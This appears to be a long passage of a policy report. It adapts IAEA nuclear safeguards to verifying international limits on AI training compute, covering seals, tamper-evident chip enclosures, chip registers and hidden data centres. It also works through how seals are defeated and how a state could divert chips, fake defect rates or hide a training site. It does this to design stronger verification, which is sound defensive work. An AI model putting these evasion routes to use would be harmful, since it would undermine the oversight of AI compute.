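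Digital signatures are a particular concern because licences, software updates and remote reports all depend on them. Two cases show how suddenly confidence in a signature system can collapse. Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, became a finalist in the US process for choosing signatures that would resist quantum computers. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for one of its proposed versions in about 53 hours on a standard laptop. The second case involved a software library from the chip maker Infineon that many devices shared. In 2017 researchers showed that the library generated keys for RSA, a widely used signature method, in a way that could let an attacker work out the secret key from the public one. The flaw affected smart cards and trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers, already in use.

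Neither case involved AI chips, and Rainbow had not become a standard. They matter here because a governed accelerator may stay in service for years, and its most basic start-up checks may be fixed in the silicon. A method its designers thought sound could fail during that time, and a state that wanted to exploit the weakness might be the first to discover it.

Designers could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that one discovery would not be enough, and by making as much of the cryptography as possible replaceable. Replacement would help only if the flaw was public and the state installed the update. Inspectors would also need evidence that does not come from the chips. Harack and colleagues recommend combining remote reports with other information, such as separate monitoring of networks and electricity.

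Such monitoring may not reveal what the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner trying to deceive them. At a site that trains AI lawfully, the classifier would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training. A three-day run on the whole site would displace all its declared work. An inspector who later checked that work might notice the gap, but only after the state had the model.

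Limiting how many chips can work together might gain more time than detecting a diversion faster. If inspectors could verify that network equipment kept the site's chips in separate groups of 3,000, a state that diverted every chip would still need 96 days to complete the forbidden training run within one group. It could finish sooner only by altering the network, which would require physical work that inspectors might see, or by training across several groups despite the slow connections between them. As methods for training over slow connections improve, the groups would have to shrink to keep the same warning time.

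## Seals and tamper-evident chips

Random checks catch a cheating state only if inspectors can recognize an altered chip when they pick one. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with casks of spent fuel, which they cannot open and measure at every visit. They verify a cask's contents once, seal it, and check the seal on later visits.

A seal is meant to stop anyone from opening a container and closing it again without leaving a trace. It is not meant to keep anyone out, so inspectors can remove the most common type by cutting its wire.

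### The container, the wire and the seal

The IAEA treats a sealing system as having three parts: the seal, the container around the material, and the means of attaching the seal, such as a metal wire or a fibre-optic cable that passes through the closure. Inspectors have to examine all three, because an intact seal means little if the container has a hole in the back or the wire has been cut and rejoined.

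The container can be the hardest part to examine. Inspectors cannot easily see the underside of a cask that weighs many tonnes, so they may run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If that seal is intact, nobody has lifted the cask. Inspectors have also begun to check containers with lasers, including a laser mapping system used on spent fuel casks in Canada in 2024.

A sealed server in a data centre would have the same three parts, but its casing is a poorer container than a steel cask. Cables and air or coolant have to pass through it, and technicians expect to open it.

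### Passive and active seals

A passive seal has no electronics to monitor it. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously checks the loop and records each opening and closing. These are the main types that the IAEA has recently used:

| Seal | Type | What identifies it | Where inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal (CAPS or E-CAP) | Passive | Unique markings inside the cap and base | IAEA headquarters in Vienna |
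| Field verifiable passive seal (FVPS) | Passive | Unique pattern etched on its surfaces | On site |
| COBRA | Passive | Random pattern of cut optical fibres | On site |
| Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) | Active | Cryptography | On site or remotely |
| Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS) | Active | Cryptography | On site or remotely |

The metal cap seal dates from the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes how an inspector threads a wire around the item and snaps a double copper cap over the point where the wire closes. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna. Staff there check its markings, so the inspector has left the plant before anyone knows whether the seal is genuine.

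The field verifiable seal removes that delay. The inspector takes three reference photographs with a special reader when fitting the seal, and compares them with new ones on the next visit. A COBRA seal closes around a multi-core fibre-optic cable and cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern unique to that seal. The IAEA has deployed about 2,000 of these a year, typically alongside metal cap seals.

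In its latest annual safeguards report, the IAEA (2025) says that the field verifiable seal is gradually replacing the metal cap seal, and that the AUAS has started to replace the EOSS. The AUAS was in use at eight facilities in four states, and engineers finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

The IAEA verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, according to Wagman. In 2023 it verified 26,000 seals of all types during 3,136 field verifications, an average of about eight per verification. Sealing each of the 100,000 accelerators at the illustrative site would take nearly four times as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Sealing the servers instead would take 12,500 seals if each server held eight accelerators.

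To divert 3,000 chips, the state would have to open at least 375 servers, or 3 per cent of the total, so checking the seals on a random sample of 76 servers would again give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detection. Most of the work would be fitting the seals, recording their identities and replacing them after repairs.

### What happens when a seal is in doubt

Sealing preserves a conclusion that inspectors have already reached, so the order of the work matters:

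1. The inspector verifies the item by counting, identifying or measuring it.
2. The inspector seals it and records the identity of the seal.
3. On a later visit, the inspector examines the container, the attachment and the seal, and compares the seal with the record.
4. If all three are sound, the earlier measurement still stands. If any is in doubt, the inspector measures the item again.

Inspectors sometimes seal material that they have not yet measured, but only to hold it in place until they can.

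A broken seal counts as an anomaly but does not prove diversion. A forklift may have caught the wire, or staff may have had to open a door in an emergency. The state must notify the IAEA of such an event by the fastest means available. Measuring the material again shows whether any is missing. If all the plutonium is still there, the broken seal did no lasting harm, and continuity of knowledge restarts from the new measurement.

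The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together on items that are very hard to measure again, so that it can still rely on one if the other fails. Using a COBRA seal with a metal cap seal has the same purpose. The two measures should fail for different reasons, so that a single accident or attack doesn't defeat both.

The extreme case is a geological repository, where operators weld spent fuel into canisters and bury it permanently. Inspectors have to resolve any doubts beforehand because nobody will be able to measure the fuel later. For Finland's repository, the IAEA is developing a system that automatically compares the operator's declarations with the Agency's own instrument records. The operator can then get confirmation that the two match before an irreversible step such as welding. A repository may be a closer model for chips than a plutonium store is.

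### How well seals resist attack

A team led by Roger Johnston, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, ran the best-known independent tests of seals. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could get past it without leaving signs that the usual inspection would detect.

In its early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, the team found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 designs it examined. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) extended the work to 198 seals, some of them electronic, in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. They demonstrated 289 attacks and defeated every seal quickly, using methods available to almost anyone.

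By 2006 the team had results for 244 seal designs, about a fifth of which played some role in nuclear safeguards. The median attack took 43 seconds and needed $5 worth of tools and supplies. A trained person could defeat 90 per cent of the designs in under three minutes and all of them in under 44 minutes. The most expensive seal cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar was associated with only about a quarter of a second more attack time.

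Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that they had defeated at least 20 seals in nuclear use somewhere in the world. They also found that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. The second finding should worry designers of governed AI chips, since most of their proposals rely on electronics.

These results do not show how the IAEA's present seals would perform. The category "nuclear use somewhere in the world" includes national programmes with their own seals and rules, and the tests came years before the field verifiable seal. An attacker in a laboratory also does not have to evade the cameras that often watch a sealed item. However, the difference between a 43-second attack and a 44-minute one would matter little to a state with its own laboratories and months to prepare.

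### Procedures matter as much as the seal

Seals may still be useful despite these test results. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found most seals then in use highly vulnerable, but thought that improving the seals or the way people used them could make them less so. The 2002 study reached a similar conclusion and added that users almost never made such changes, even simple ones.

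The procedures for a seal cover its purchase, storage, fitting, inspection and disposal, as well as record-keeping and the training of inspectors. The team came to believe that a modest seal can provide excellent security if the procedures are good, and that a sophisticated seal with careless procedures can be worse than none because people trust it. For example, a unique marking on a seal is useless unless someone compares it with the record.

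Treaty inspectors may also be forbidden to touch the sealed item. They may have to watch while the host state's own staff fit or remove the seal, and few seals are designed for an installer who wants them to fail. Johnston and colleagues mention several procedures that help, such as letting the inspector keep the used parts for examination. An inspector can also choose at random which of several identical seals the staff will fit and which to take away for testing, so the host cannot know in advance whether a doctored seal would be fitted or tested.

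They also warn against confusing inventory with security. An honest owner can use a radio tag to find a box, but the tag's designers seldom planned for an owner who wants to deceive. Users still come to treat such tags as protection, and the same could happen with a register of AI chips. A serial number label helps inspectors count chips, but it does not prove that the chip under it is the one they saw last year.

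The IAEA responds to such criticism by having its own staff or outside experts try to defeat a seal in a formal vulnerability assessment, which the seal must pass before the Agency authorises it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) explains why this should start early. If assessors find a fault only after the design is final, the Agency may lose years of work or have to abandon the seal. Involving assessors during design costs more and takes longer, but it removes faults while they are still cheap to fix. The developers of VOID-3, an adhesive label seal, worked this way.

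Johnston's co-authorship suggests that the Agency's best-known critic did not disagree much with its process. But an outsider who knows that a seal passed an assessment still does not know how long it resisted attack, or who attacked it. The IAEA does report that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025, but that figure measures breakdowns, so a seal that someone had defeated without trace would count as working.

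### Seals that erase a secret

Johnston and colleagues think most tamper detection has a basic flaw. An ordinary seal must record that someone has opened it and preserve that record until the inspector arrives, perhaps months later. Meanwhile, the intruder has the seal and can try to hide the record or substitute a fresh seal.

They propose the reverse, which they call "anti-evidence". The inspector stores a secret in the seal, and the seal erases it when opened. At the next visit, the inspector checks that the secret is still there. An intruder can't hide the opening by substituting a copy of the seal, because even a perfect copy would need the secret, which no longer exists on the site.

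They built several such seals. One, the Time Trap, contains less than $8 worth of parts. When someone opens the container, it displays the time and a code for that minute, and erases the codes for all later times. If the time or code is wrong when the inspector opens the container, someone has already opened it. The code also shows headquarters that the inspector checked the seal, since only headquarters knows what the code should be.

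Erasing secrets moves part of the risk to the people who keep the other copy. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2005 that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its inspectors. An agency holding the secrets for every governed accelerator in a country would be an obvious target for that country's spies.

Active seals are easier to adapt to chips than seals made of a wire and a copper cap, because a governed accelerator already holds a secret, the private key with which it signs its reports. An enclosure that destroys this key when opened works as an active seal. Once it has been opened, the chip can no longer produce a valid signature, and the inspector can discover this remotely by checking the chip's next report.

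### Enclosures for chips

The simplest tamper-evident enclosure for a chip is passive. The manufacturer covers the chip or the whole circuit board with a material that has a random visible pattern, and an inspector photographs the pattern and later compares it with the photograph, as with the field verifiable seal. The enclosure needs no power and cannot fail electronically, but an inspector has to check it in person.

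Another design wraps the board in a fine mesh of conductors and uses the mesh's electrical properties as a fingerprint. Manufacturing variations make each mesh slightly different. Every time the device starts up, an internal circuit measures the mesh and calculates the secret key from the measurements. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the circuit no longer produces the correct key. Engineers call a component with such built-in randomness a physical unclonable function. The random cuts in a COBRA seal serve the same purpose, but a device with a mesh reads its own pattern.

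The fingerprint also varies a little with temperature and age, so the circuit has to tolerate small changes. This tolerance is an alarm threshold like the one for material unaccounted for. Setting it too tight makes untampered chips lose their keys in hot weather, but loosening it too much may let a very fine drill go undetected. Ansari notes that physical unclonable functions could also identify chips in a register, but cites a judgement that their security and feasibility need more research.

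In a third design, a battery-powered circuit constantly monitors the enclosure and wipes the stored key if it detects a cut, an X-ray or an unusual temperature. Banks have long protected the machines that hold their cryptographic keys this way. The key is lost when the battery runs out, but the circuit can react during an intrusion rather than at the next start-up.

### A processor that checks the chip's work

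The best-known proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues designed. It puts a second chip, the guarantee processor, in a secure enclosure with the accelerator. All instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator pass through this processor, which encrypts and authenticates them.

From this position, the processor can do more than show that the enclosure is closed. It can count the operations in a training run without counting any twice, and record a fingerprint of the training data. By accounting for all of the chip's computing, it can also support a claim that the chip did not run a particular computation. Scher and Thiergart add that it could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the accelerator may communicate with.

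When a FlexHEG device detects an intrusion, it wipes its secrets, and the missing key is enough to show that someone tampered with it. Some versions go beyond tamper evidence by also blowing tiny fuses, which makes the chip useless to the state that opened it. A seal, by contrast, leaves the plutonium as useful as it was before.

An alternative design by Petrie spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the accelerator itself instead of using an enclosure. Each block stops part of the chip from working unless it receives a valid licence. A block needs under 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to get past many blocks, but Ansari points out that they are all exposed on the chip's surface. He also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the defences that smartcards and payment terminals need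 against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage.

An enclosure lets designers concentrate their defences at one boundary, but it also creates a single point of failure. It may also slow the accelerator, since everything has to pass through the guarantee processor, and nobody has published a measurement of any slowdown. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security components such as OpenTitan or Caliptra so that outsiders can examine the design.

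Intel's SGX, a secure area in its processors, is meant to hide data even from the computer's owner, but researchers have broken into it repeatedly, with attacks that include Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Nvidia's H100 has its own secure area, but Ansari cites a RAND finding that the chip's existing features do not protect its operation from physical attack. These failures don't mean that every secure enclosure will fail, but they do suggest that outsiders should spend a long time attacking a FlexHEG device before any treaty relies on it, as the IAEA tries to arrange for its seals.

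This testing had not begun by April 2026, when Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated or physically attacked either of Petrie's two designs. Ansari relied on published work, so a chip company or an intelligence agency may have got further in private. Johnston's team had physical seals to test, but for a governed accelerator the public evidence provides no detection probability to use in the sampling formula.

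### Nothing simple to measure again

If a seal on a plutonium container fails, the inspector can measure the plutonium, but a chip has no equivalent quantity to measure. Rerouting a few circuits changes neither the chip's weight nor its serial number, and the altered chip may pass every ordinary test. To look for the change, a laboratory would have to destroy the chip by taking it apart, then compare its layers with the original design. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, but the framework's designers do not think that level is feasible yet.

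A stolen key is worse because the theft may leave the chip unchanged, and nobody can measure whether a copy of the key exists elsewhere.

Inspectors could instead replace the suspect chip. At mid-2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per accelerator, replacing all eight chips in a server would cost about $250,000. An agreement might require the state to pay this whenever it could not explain a broken seal. Replacing all 100,000 accelerators at the site would cost about $3.1 billion. Replacement would also make the old key useless if verifiers stopped accepting it.

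Another answer is to assume that the state misused the chips for the whole time since the last inspection, and to add that time to a running total of unverified computing. Suppose inspectors find a broken seal on an eight-chip server 30 days after they last found it intact. The state has had those chips for at most 240 chip-days, less than a thousandth of the 290,000 that the forbidden run requires. The inspectors can raise the alarm only if the total gets close to 290,000. About 1,200 servers would have to come under suspicion in the same month to reach it. With yearly visits, about 100 would be enough.

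So chips have a substitute for measuring again, but it limits the damage without revealing what happened. It works only if inspectors know when each seal was last sound and promptly remove or clear the suspect server. It fails if the state has found a flaw that all the chips share, because the state could then compromise them without breaking any seals.

### Repairs and cooling

Technicians may have to open an AI server within a year, whereas a cask of spent fuel may stay shut for decades. At the failure rate assumed earlier, one accelerator in 20 each year, technicians at the illustrative site would replace about 5,000 accelerators a year. About two-thirds of the eight-chip servers would go a year without a failed accelerator. If the inspectors sealed whole racks of 72 chips to use fewer seals, only about one rack in 40 would go a year without one. Technicians would also have to open the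 equipment to replace failed fans, power supplies and cables.

If the state's technicians carried out each repair alone and inspectors visited monthly to clear and reseal the opened servers, each repair would leave eight chips unverified for 15 days on average. Even if nobody cheated, 5,000 repairs a year would add up to 600,000 chip-days of unverified computing, enough for two forbidden runs. The total would fall to 140,000 chip-days with weekly visits and to 20,000 with daily ones.

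Nuclear operators expect the same difficulty at Sweden's planned repository, where staff will seal and unseal transport casks roughly every day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes sending inspectors to do all of this as an onerous burden on the IAEA. Current practice allows an operator either to fit a seal or to remove it, but not both. A data centre could follow the same rule by letting its technicians open a server under a camera but allowing only an inspector to close it with a new seal.

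Designers could also avoid most of the openings by sealing something smaller than a server. If the enclosure contains only the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor, technicians can replace a fan or a cable without opening it. If the accelerator fails, they can swap the whole sealed unit. Cooling makes this design harder, because a modern accelerator gives off several hundred watts of heat, which has to leave the enclosure through metal or liquid. The coolant joints should be outside the enclosure so that technicians can fix a leak there without breaking the seal.

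Inspectors would need to pay as much attention to failed units as to working ones. An enclosure that detects an intrusion destroys its chip, but even a site that follows the rules has 5,000 dead chips a year. A state laboratory could ruin 50 chips while learning to open them and raise the number of failures by only 1 per cent. Inspectors should therefore collect every dead unit, or at least choose at random which ones to examine, and treat a missing one as a broken seal.

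False alarms would also disable accelerators. If a faulty sensor caused one enclosure in a thousand to wipe its key each year, the site would lose 100 accelerators, at a cost of about $3 million. The owner would then press for less sensitive sensors, which would be easier for an attacker to evade.

The IAEA has begun to monitor whole areas so that it needs fewer individual seals. Its laser curtain detects anyone who enters a defined part of a storage site, and by the end of 2024 it was in use at five facilities in four states. A similar system could detect people entering a server hall. But in a busy data centre people would enter every day, and inspectors would still need to know what they did there.

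### Chips compromised before sealing

A seal preserves an item in whatever condition it was in when sealed. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium first, so they know what they are sealing, but checking a chip before sealing it is as hard as checking it later. If someone inserted a backdoor when the chip was designed, made or packaged, the enclosure would protect the backdoor too, and every later inspection would correctly find the seal intact.

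Ansari ranks this threat above attacks on individual chips, and each side in an agreement would fear a different form of it. A country that imports governed accelerators might suspect that the exporter can spy on them or switch them off. The exporter might distrust chips that the other country makes itself, because a government with influence over the factory could have every chip built with a hidden way around its meter.

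An open-source design addresses only part of this problem. Experts from both countries can read it and agree that it is sound, but they still need evidence that the factory made what the design shows. Inspectors would have to take finished chips apart and compare them with the plans. If the whole production run carries the same backdoor, examining one chip is as informative as examining a thousand. But it is hard to recognise a few hostile circuits among 80 billion transistors, and to get a manufacturer to hand over the plans of the accelerator itself, which it regards as its most valuable secrets.

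Inspectors could also randomly choose which finished chips went to which country and which went to the laboratory, so that a factory could not send clean chips to the laboratory and altered ones to a particular customer. This fits with Harack and colleagues' suggestion that inspectors watch chips being made and installed, which is conceivable because the industry is small. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the 14-nanometre level or below. Inspectors would have far fewer places to cover if continuity of knowledge began at the factory rather than at the data centre.

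### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari cites a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari puts the total for the mechanisms a treaty would need at six to eight years or more.

Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034 on the 2024 figures. Ansari compares this with the period in which a few manufacturers dominate advanced chips, so governments can require all of them to include a mechanism. That period might end around 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Only the fastest schedule would finish before the earlier date, and only by a few months.

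Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in November 2024. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Retrofitting could save much of the four years that new chips would otherwise take to replace old ones. If work had started at once, that version would have been ready by November 2026, but in April there was still no fabricated device to test. The delay is stronger evidence of how little anyone had invested than of whether the design can work.

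Another drawback of retrofitting is that the state would already have had the chips, perhaps for years, before they were enclosed, so nobody could be sure they were unaltered. An inspector would have to accept them as they were or test a sample to destruction before sealing the rest.

The timetable also depends on how strong the enclosure has to be. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, and an early version that only leaves evidence of tampering would be easier to build than one that withstands attack by a state laboratory. Ordinary seals and cameras on servers would be easier still, since the IAEA already makes and uses both. Years before any chip could report on its own work, inspectors could use them to detect that someone had opened a server, though not to learn what an unopened server was computing.

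## Chips and data centres that were never declared

Seals and random checks protect only the chips that inspectors know about. A state that wanted to complete the forbidden run in 96 days at the illustrative site would have to alter 3,000 declared accelerators and hope that inspectors missed them all. If it had 3,000 more in a building that it never declared, it could do the run there instead. Inspectors could then examine all 100,000 accelerators at the declared site and find nothing wrong.

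A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is accurate, and complete if it includes everything the state had to report. Inspectors can check correctness by comparing the declaration with what they find at the declared sites. Checking completeness is harder, because they have to look for undeclared items in places the state has not told them about.

### Iraq's secret programme

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared plants (Mayhew, *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, 2021). Its agreements covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities but included few explicit procedures for finding anything a state had not declared. The Agency assumed that national intelligence services would uncover secret programmes, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study by the Office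 of Technology Assessment for the US Congress.

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. In its statement for 1990, the IAEA thought it reasonable to conclude that the material it safeguarded "remained in peaceful nuclear activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for".

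After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq. They soon located most of the declared material, some of which Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. They also found a large programme that Iraq had never declared. Iraq had built calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets, and had worked on other enrichment methods and a weapon design. It admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, almost 40 significant quantities. Mayhew cites an estimate that the programme could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993.

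Inspectors pieced this together from several kinds of evidence. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the first team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The next team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by another exit. Other inspectors chased it and photographed nearly a hundred lorries loaded with equipment.

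The IAEA could have met every quantity and timeliness goal for the declared parts of Tuwaitha and still missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. The goals measured how well inspectors would detect declared material going missing, and Iraq also had undeclared uranium, some imported and some from a fertiliser plant.

### New powers and new methods

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed that comprehensive agreements also covered undeclared material. That year inspectors found that North Korea had apparently separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 the Agency began Programme 93+2, a review of how it could check that declarations were complete. In 1995 the Board approved the proposed measures that the Agency already had the authority to take. Those that needed states to grant new authority became the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997.

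A state with an additional protocol has to describe much more than its nuclear material. The IAEA glossary's examples include the buildings on nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research, uranium mines, the manufacture of nuclear equipment and exports of listed equipment. The state makes its first declaration within 180 days and reports exports every quarter. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. If it had lied, inspectors would have had a specific claim to test.

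Environmental sampling lets inspectors test a state's claims. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cloth, or collects soil, plants or water, and a laboratory checks the sample for uranium and plutonium. Laboratories can identify less than a billionth of a gram, and even thorough washing rarely removes every particle. In Iraq, samples contained uranium with so little uranium-235 that it could only have come from separation with magnets or lasers, which helped disprove the government's cover stories.

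IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed the Iraqi programme. That may be true of the programme as it was, but a government that expected sampling would have kept secret work away from declared sites. Sampling is much weaker when inspectors don't know where to look. Wind scatters the particles they are trying to detect, good filters catch most of them, and a network of air-monitoring stations would be very expensive. Contamination can also make samples misleading. A scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried tiny particles from there to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors unknowingly collected them with their samples.

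### Planning for a whole country

Once it had more information about each state, the IAEA began to plan its work for the country as a whole instead of plant by plant, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Planners start from the acquisition paths described earlier. They consider a path plausible if it could give the state a significant quantity within five years, without judging whether the government intends to follow it. They then concentrate on the most important steps, such as those that many paths share.

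The plan also depends on six "state-specific factors": the state's agreement and the Agency's latest conclusion about the state, its nuclear industry, its accounting system, the measures inspectors can use there in practice, how well it cooperates, and the Agency's experience in the country.

If inspectors find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with an additional protocol, the Agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. At the end of 2019, 69 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements in force had this status, according to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*. The Agency can then inspect the state's declared plants less intensively, so wrongly concluding that the state has declared everything also weakens the checks on those plants.

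Some governments think the state-level concept gives the IAEA too much discretion, and the dispute became public in 2012. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that Russia questioned whether information from other governments would make safeguards biased and subjective. Bytchkov and Cooley, writing for a project of Russian and American experts, list further concerns. The analysis depends on each team's judgement of how long a state would need to acquire a missing capability, and cooperation is hard to measure objectively. Even the state concerned cannot see its plan, and no outsider has assessed how well the plans work.

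Defenders reply that little of this is new. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, write that the IAEA has long used such factors. The IAEA maintains that the factors are based on fact, that the list of six is exhaustive, and that the concept gives inspectors no new rights. It adds that the great majority of its information comes from states and its own inspections. Its supplementary report to the Board (IAEA, 2014) also covers working practices meant to ensure consistency between countries.

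This answers the legal objection better than the one about secrecy. Inspectors cannot search every building in a country, so somebody has to decide where to look. In Iraq, they would probably have missed the magnets without intelligence photographs. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that the Agency cannot verify intelligence independently (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026). He thinks it can use a tip to ask questions but needs other evidence before going further.

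A chip inspectorate would face a stronger version of the same argument. It would have good reason to inspect a country with its own chip factories more closely than one without, and the country with factories would call this discrimination. The inspectorate might find the difference in treatment easier to defend if it published the factors it considers and their weights, but kept its choice of sites secret.

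### Six layers of verification for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025 by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, adapts the IAEA's safeguards approach for AI. It considers rules on computing jobs that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would test whether a declaration is correct by checking that the declared computing happened as described and obeyed the rules. They would also test whether it is complete, by checking that declared data centres did no other large jobs and that the state had no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

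A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching misuse at declared sites but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, a well-informed state would build a hidden site, and the chance of catching it would be about 20 per cent.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle carry out all these checks alone:

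| Layer | What it covers | How ready it was in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what each chip ran; chips that refuse unapproved work | Basic versions on sale but probably breakable; may require replacing millions of chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips; combined with tracking chips from the factory | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
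| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with declared work; combined with locked servers | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | All the checks | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | All the checks | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | All the checks, perhaps without the state's cooperation | Already in use; hard for third parties to verify |

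The hardware layers help least with hidden sites, because a sensor in a declared building records nothing about a building elsewhere. They cover hidden sites only if someone has tracked every chip, or if every chip has a lock that stops it from running without permission. To ensure that every chip has the lock, inspectors would first have to find the factories and the older data centres.

The layers that rely on people do not have this problem. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254, and any of them might disclose what they know. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small group under surveillance, and the project will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

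Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every evasion method they identified, but they expect determined states to get around the hardware layers until much more research is done. They counted $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 for devices like FlexHEG, about the price of 130 accelerators.

### A register that starts at the factory

The most direct way to find out whether a state has declared all its chips is to know how many it should have. A register would be used to track each advanced chip from manufacture through sale, installation, resale and destruction. Inspectors would visit random samples of registered chips to confirm that they were at their recorded locations.

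Checking a small random sample of registered chips can be enough to detect diversion to a secret site. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 3,000 of 2 million registered chips had gone to a secret site, about 1,530 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, by the formula given earlier. At the rate Shavit assumes, two inspectors could do that many checks in a year, not counting travel.

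A missing chip proves little if its owner can claim that it broke and was scrapped. At the failure rate assumed earlier, 2 million chips would produce 100,000 failures a year, and a state would need to invent only 3,000 more. The register therefore has to include proof that failed chips were destroyed. Location checks would help in the meantime, because a registered chip that stopped responding would prompt an immediate inquiry. They would not detect unregistered chips, because no server would challenge them.

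Factories would need similar attention. A factory that makes a million chips a year could keep 3,000 working chips off the register by falsely reporting 0.3 per cent of its output as defective. A plutonium plant could hide material in much the same way by exaggerating its waste. The remedy is also similar, since inspectors could count the rejected chips and watch their destruction. Following the example of the additional protocol, inspectors could also track the machines and specialised parts that chip factories buy, which might reveal a factory that a state had not declared.

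Millions of chips were in use before any such register existed. Inspectors would have to use sales records to work out where those chips went, much as they reconstructed South Africa's past uranium production after it gave up its nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that a scheme could exempt small owners, which would leave another gap. If the exemption covered anyone with up to 16 chips, as in the treaty draft discussed earlier, 188 exempt owners could hold 3,000 between them. Whether they could train a model together would depend on how well distributed training worked.

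In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and assessed how feasible an AI version of each would be, given technical, institutional, political and time constraints. Krawec gives a hardware inventory of each data centre a low feasibility rating because no international body has the power to demand one. Voluntary reports by AI companies get a medium rating because companies already publish some information about their models but would have to agree to publish more.

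### Evidence from outside

Krawec gives the highest rating to a public database of open sources. The IAEA already has one, which collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. A research group could build a version for AI that includes shipping data and patents, and it wouldn't need permission from any government or company.

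This rating measures how easy the tool would be to build, not how many hidden data centres it would find. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. The IAEA uses open sources mainly to check states' declarations, so a database would be more useful once there is an inventory to compare it with.

Satellites could help to find large data centres, which need buildings, power lines and cooling. How small a site they could find is less clear. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that infrared sensors on aircraft or satellites could detect a small plutonium reactor giving off 30 megawatts of heat. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the heat from different numbers of chips compares as follows:

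| Accelerators | Length of the forbidden run | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 days | 140 megawatts |
| 21,000 | 14 days | 30 megawatts |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 4 megawatts |
| 800 | 1 year | 1 megawatt |

An undeclared copy of the whole illustrative site would be hard to hide, but 3,000 accelerators give off only about a seventh as much heat as the reactor. A state could put them in an industrial area or next to a power station, where the heat would attract less attention. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same point about reactors. The state could also put the accelerators in an ordinary data centre that stores email and films.

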